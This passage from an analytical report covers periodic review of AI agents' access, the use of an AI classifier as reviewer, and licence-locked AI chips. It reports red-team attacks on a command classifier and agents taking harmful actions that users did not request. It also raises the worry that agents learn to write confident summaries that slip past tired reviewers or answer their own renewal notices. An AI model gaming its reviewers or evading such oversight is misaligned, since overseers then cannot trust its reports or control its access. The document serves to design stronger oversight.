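The fakes also have to resemble real unwanted agents. If they all have odd names, reviewers will learn to spot the names, and the measured catch rate will rise even though reviewers catch no more real unwanted agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of gaming, and point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that a company could later use in performance reviews. They suggest giving reviewers who miss a fake a break, different duties or retraining. They report no trial of these proposals.

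### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers have catch rates *q*₁ and *q*₂ and make their mistakes independently, and either of them can refuse, together they catch

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

Two people who each catch 13.6% of unwanted agents at each renewal would together catch about 25%, if their misses are independent. With quarterly renewals, the average time an unwanted agent keeps access would fall from 617 days to about 310. If they miss exactly the same agents, adding the second person leaves the catch rate at 13.6%.

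The rule for combining the reviewers' answers matters even more. If access ends only when both refuse, two independent reviewers catch 1.8% of unwanted agents, and the average time those agents keep access rises to 13 years. Letting either reviewer end access cuts off more of the agents that people need. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of those, the pair refuses 19%, or about 152 of 800 renewals a year instead of 80.

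In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the human testers and the automated classifier were far from independent reviewers. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, though at their usual rate they would have caught about 16. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so some of the commands were probably hard for both to catch.

A company can run the same calculation on the fake renewals it plants. It takes the fakes that the first reviewer approved and counts how many the second one refuses. If the second reviewer does much worse on those than on the fakes the first one refused, the two share a weakness, and giving one of them different evidence would help more than hiring a third reviewer.

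### An AI model as the decider

An AI model could be the second reviewer, or the only one. The best argument for using a model is that it doesn't tire. In Anthropic's study, the classifier's catch rate stayed level regardless of session length. A model also has no departmental interests to protect, and software can give it evidence that the agent did not write. For instance, Anthropic's classifier now receives the actual state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

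Outsiders can test a model with cases its developer has never seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier and shared some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried a second set it had kept back. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these artificial attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work may be quite different.

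The main argument against an AI decider is that it may miss the same harms as the agent. Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, and it also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. If the grader and the classifier miss the same kind of harm, the comparison would make the classifier look better than it is.

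An agent might also learn what its reviewer overlooks. Mitchell and colleagues worry that training on people's approvals could reward agents for writing confident summaries that tired people accept. The same could happen if the reviewer is a model whose approvals are used to train the agent, and every copy of that model would have the same weaknesses.

Giving the same model different instructions is not enough to make its judgments independent. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. It labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one, but the roles differed mostly in how much risk they accepted. If the model doesn't detect that a disguised command deletes files, it will miss the danger in all three roles.

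A model from another developer, using evidence the agent can't edit, is probably more independent than a copy of the agent reading the agent's own report, though none of these studies measured how much more. Like simpler automatic checks, an AI decider may have no way to learn that the company has changed its plans. It is better suited to finding fresh evidence, such as replies that suppliers disputed, and showing it to someone who knows those plans.

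### AI chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers want the chips that train and run AI models to work only while they hold an unexpired licence from an outside authority, such as a regulator. They call this *offline licensing* because the chip can check a licence without an internet connection.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, credits the idea to reports by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues, and works out a simple version that a software update could add to existing chips:

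1. The authority signs a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and allows a certain amount of work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
2. The chip checks the signature and its own name, and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as it works.
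4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

In other versions, the chip slows down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND report describing chips that fall back to 1% of their normal performance.

A later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would make the lock much harder to remove by building thousands of tiny security circuits into each chip. Each circuit controls an essential operation and produces a random number that the authority has to sign, so an old licence is useless. A thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

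The chip's owner can't sign a licence and so can't renew it alone, but this doesn't ensure that anyone makes a fresh decision. Petrie's later paper treats how the authority decides as out of scope. The 2024 paper predicts that owners could automate most of the reporting and licence entry, and describes a variant in which the authority immediately signs requests from chips it has already authorised. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with a thousand circuits each need two licences per circuit per day, or two billion signatures a day, which software would have to produce. The random number proves only that the request is new, so the authority may renew a licence without learning anything more about the owner.

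The authority would have to make a real decision about each owner, perhaps once a quarter, with software issuing licences in between. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that the authority consider current risk levels, the owner's legal status and compliance with safety rules. Much of that information would come from the owner, but random inspections would provide independent evidence. Petrie (2024) notes that an authority could stop licensing any chips that an inspector finds missing. Petrie also argues that the chip makers should not decide, because they would have a commercial reason not to refuse.

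A refusal would take effect only when the owner's current licences run out. In the 2024 design, an owner could also save up licences and keep working after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie's later design largely prevents this, because each licence is issued in response to one random number. But Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down a data centre. An owner who had just been refused could keep working for those few days too.

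US lawmakers have considered the idea but moved towards tracking chips instead. In 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would track exported AI chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven other lawmakers introduced that May, would require companies to verify where their chips are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that did not require kill switches and left the question of slowing chips down for a later study.

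In March 2026, a House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would let the government choose among several methods, including location checks and periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an audit they expect. A manager who knows the date of an access review could likewise put things in order just beforehand. In November 2026, the act was one of three chip bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by 4 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add three export-control bills, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

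The technology is also not ready yet. Ansari says off-switches built into chips still need research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years before enough chips have them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and warns that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

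Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes the whole approach. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips without such limits, but the risk is real. Someone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key could eventually stop all the chips. Petrie would keep backups in several places and require several parties to sign, which makes theft harder but gives each renewal more ways to fail.

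Ansari thinks the strongest objection is political. Many countries would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could stop by withholding a signature. PC Gamer reports that China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did. Sharing the decision among several governments might reassure some buyers, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

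### A design for the mailbox agent

The mailbox agent needs nothing so elaborate. Its company could let software renew the hourly tokens as before, under a grant that ends after 90 days. The issuer would keep that date, and no token could outlast it. The four questions about any renewal would then have these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who starts the renewal? | The accounts manager, after a notice from the issuer on day 76 |
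| Who can refuse it? | The manager, by not asking, or a reviewer from another department, who changes every year |
| What evidence does the decider look at? | The manager's new statement of what the agent is for, supplier complaints, and 20 of the quarter's replies that the mail server picks at random |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The agent can no longer send mail from day 83, and loses all access on day 90 |

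The notice has to go to the manager's own phone or mailbox, because the agent might answer it if it went to the accounts mailbox. The mail server picks the replies so that the agent can't choose its best work. If one reply in ten is nonsense, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one nonsense reply.

During the last week of the grant, the agent can still draft replies, but a person has to send them. This helps people notice a forgotten renewal before the agent stops completely, without extending the grant. The company can set the end date for the middle of the month, when fewer invoices arrive. After three renewals, the manager has to apply for a new grant, and the reviewer spends longer on it. The company also plants 40 false requests a year across all its agents.

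Suppose the company uses this design for 200 agents. The times and error rates below are guesses that a real company should replace with its own figures.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year, for 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' requests | 800 at 5 minutes | 67 hours |
| Ordinary renewals | 600 at 10 minutes | 100 hours |
| New applications | 200 at 45 minutes | 150 hours |
| Planted requests | 40 at 10 minutes | 7 hours |
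| Agents that temporarily can't send | Managers are late with 5% of requests | 40, for up to a week each |
| Wanted agents that stop | 1% through silence, 2% through a wrong refusal | 24 |

The reviews take about 320 hours a year, roughly a fifth of one person's job. The mailbox agent would lose the right to send about once every five years and would stop by mistake about once every eight years.

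In return, unwanted agents lose their access much sooner. Suppose half the managers don't ask for a renewal once they no longer need an agent. Their unwanted agents keep access for 45 days on average, or slightly less for sending mail. The other managers ask every time out of habit, so only the reviewer can stop their agents. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of these agents at ordinary renewals and 75% at new applications, they keep access for about 220 days. The average for all unwanted agents is about 134 days. With automatic renewal and no end date, they would keep access until somebody happened to notice them.

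For an agent that only reads a public calendar, even 90 minutes of review a year is probably too much, and a one-year grant that the manager can renew alone would be enough. An agent that can pay suppliers may justify a shorter grant and a second reviewer who looks at different evidence. Neither arrangement would stop an agent from causing harm within an afternoon, so the company still needs limits on what each agent can do and a way to revoke its access immediately.
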